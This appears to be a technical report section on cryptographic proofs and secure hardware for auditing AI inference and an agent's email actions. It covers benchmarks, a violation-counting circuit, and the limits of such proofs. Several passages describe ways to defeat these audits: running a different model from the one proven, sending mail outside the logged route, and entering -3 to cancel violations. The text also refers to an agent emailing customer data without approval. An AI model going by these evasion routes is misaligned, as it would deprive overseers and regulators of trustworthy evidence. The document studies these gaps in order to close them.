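By November 2026, full proofs had reached models of a size that companies use. The largest was Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with several partners, proves the model's output while keeping its weights secret.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
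| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters |
| Proving time on one GPU | 58.8 seconds for a single request of 1,024 tokens; about 9 seconds each in batches of 24 | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens; 398 seconds for 16,384 |
| Overhead | About 72 times normal serving, and 94 times at the heaviest load | 41 to 50 times |
| Proof size | 19 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
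| Checking time | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The FlashProve figures come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, except the time for a single request, which comes from *Maverick* (2026). Committing to the model takes another 39 minutes, but one commitment covers about 16 million requests.

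Solberg estimates that a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. The proofs leak a little information about the model, and roughly 20,000 of them would reveal a secret set of weights, so Sable currently suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve avoids this leak, but Solberg points out that by default it proves only one token of a reply. An optional setting checks every token against a looser standard.

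Progress has been fast. In 2024, a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model took up to 15 minutes. Even so, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey published in June 2026, described such systems as "early-stage infrastructure" and not a replacement for ordinary serving.

Some methods need less computation but offer less secrecy. The system in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a model's whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals small parts of it for checking, including some of the model's weights. In the same comparison, an older proof system took 388 seconds to prove a run of a model with 7 billion parameters.

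### Proving the email rule

The email run described earlier contains four model calls. If each used 4,096 tokens, Sable's proofs would take about six minutes and cost 26 cents per email. Proofs for the 14,120 emails in the October example would take about 60 days of GPU time and cost about $3,600. They would show that a particular model wrote the emails, but not that anyone approved them, because approval happens outside the model.

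It is much cheaper to prove that a committed rule-checker ran on every tool call in the log. Suppose the log also stores fingerprints of the text each approver saw and the text the mail server sent. For email number i, let eᵢ be 1 if the email went outside the company, dᵢ be 1 if the policy check flagged customer data, and aᵢ be 1 if an authorised person had already approved the same text. All three are otherwise 0. The number of violations is then

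V = Σ eᵢ dᵢ (1 − aᵢ)

In C(x, w) = y, the public input x would contain the last fingerprint of October's log and a fingerprint of the list of authorised approvers. The secret w would be the log and the list, and y would be the number of violations. C would recalculate the hash chain to check that the company used the committed log, compare the fingerprints and times for each email, and count the violations. The auditor would learn that three flagged emails went out without approval, but would see no names, addresses or messages.

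Most of the work would be recalculating the hash chain. With five entries per email and the average record size of 524 bytes that Shah and Kathrotia measured, the log would fill about 635,000 blocks of 64 bytes. Solberg's system takes 2.8 microseconds to prove the hashing of one block, so the month's log would take about 1.8 seconds. This excludes committing to the values and keeping them secret, so a complete proof would take longer, but still far less than 60 days.

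*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) presents a way to prove that an agent's output matches a replay closely enough, without revealing either text. These proofs take 0.17 to 0.75 seconds, while a proof of the whole model run in another system takes about two minutes. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) describes a proof of concept that shows a single request satisfied a policy while keeping some details about the agent private.

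Secure hardware could also block unapproved emails. The company could run the approval step in a protected environment that holds the only password for the mail account. An attestation would then show that the approved code controlled every email sent from that account. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a related method that lets users check that a public guardrail ran on an agent's response, while the rest of the agent stays private.

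### What the proof leaves open

The proof covers only the tool calls in the log. If the agent sent an email by another route, the count would still be three. The mail provider could narrow this gap by signing its own list of sent messages, and C could check that every message on the list has a log entry. This check would miss emails sent from a different account.

The inputs may also be false. In the October example, the policy check missed about 200 emails that contained customer data. For each of these, dᵢ is 0, so the formula counts no violation. If a trainee used the team leader's account, the proof would treat the approval as valid. Song lists false information from outside tools among the things FlashProve-Next doesn't protect against.

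The rule may not capture everything the law requires. The email that disclosed the home address would pass, because the policy check didn't flag it and a person approved it in any case. A data protection authority would want to know whether the company had a lawful reason to send the address, which the formula doesn't check.

A dishonest company could also keep proving things about the audited model while running another, as Scaramuzza and colleagues acknowledge. They mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars behaved differently during official tests. In their example, a bank proves that its approved model scored a set of approved inputs correctly, but that proof alone might not reveal that the bank uses a different model in practice. They recommend adding secure hardware or signed records to show what is running.

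The proof can still be useful despite these limits. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes secure hardware for a public agency that uses AI to help score grant applications. Bicakci writes that attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision", but it would give a rejected applicant evidence that the agency used the declared model and scoring rules, and that nobody altered the score afterwards.

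### Flaws in secure hardware

Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack protected environments, for example by observing a processor's timing or interfering with its memory. Schnabl and colleagues argue that because an attestation identifies the software version, verifiers can stop accepting versions with known flaws. They also suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers. This makes a false result harder to produce, but it also gives attackers more chances to steal the model, since they need to break only one of the systems.

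Physical attacks are a particular concern when the company under audit owns the machine. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the chip maker NVIDIA says that its protection doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. Using a machine in an independent data centre would reduce this risk, but the auditor would then have to trust the data centre.

Companies are starting to use secure hardware to keep customers' prompts private. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November that it was testing such a service. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes similar research. Miller also describes a test that planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. Afterwards, the reseller OpenRouter disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs only on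 secure hardware. This doesn't show that the hardware failed, because a prompt can also leak before it reaches the protected machine or through a fault in the approved code.

### Can auditors judge the code?

An auditor with a valid proof still has to know that C expresses the right rule, and few auditors can read such code. A small omission can make the proof useless. If C did not require each dᵢ to be 0 or 1, the company could enter −3 for one unapproved external email. This would cancel the three real violations, and the proof would correctly show a total of zero.

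Experts could review a standard rule-checker once and publish its fingerprint, and many companies could then use that checker. A company that wanted to keep its detection patterns secret could show them to one reviewer under supervision. The reviewer would publish a cryptographic commitment to the patterns, and everyone else could check that later proofs used the same ones.

Software can do part of this work. FlashProve's builders used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is sound and doesn't reveal secret data. They also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean to compare with the fast one. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic still doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

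### Legal standing and real use

Authorities enforcing the AI Act can demand the logs, so a company probably couldn't send a proof instead, though it could offer one as further evidence. A proof also wouldn't satisfy a person's right to an explanation. In the Austrian credit case, Dun & Bradstreet could have proved that it applied its formula correctly, but CK still wouldn't have known why she was refused.

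The type of proof may affect its value in court. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* uses proofs that convince only one chosen auditor, so that no one can pass them on as evidence. Some proofs may also become unreliable over time. Scaramuzza and colleagues warn that a large quantum computer could break the systems they tested. They accept this risk because they expect the proofs to matter for only five to ten years, but the AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years.

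Published work consists mostly of prototypes and designs. Scaramuzza and colleagues used a fictional bank and left trials with real companies for later, and Bicakci's grant system is a proposal. Neither paper reports a regulator accepting such a proof or an auditor relying on one in a real case. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents compliance as a possible future use, including checks on whether companies respect limits on the pace of AI development. The technology company noze writes that logs are still the best proof available in production today, and that Amazon's Bedrock service for renting models doesn't log model calls unless the customer turns logging on.
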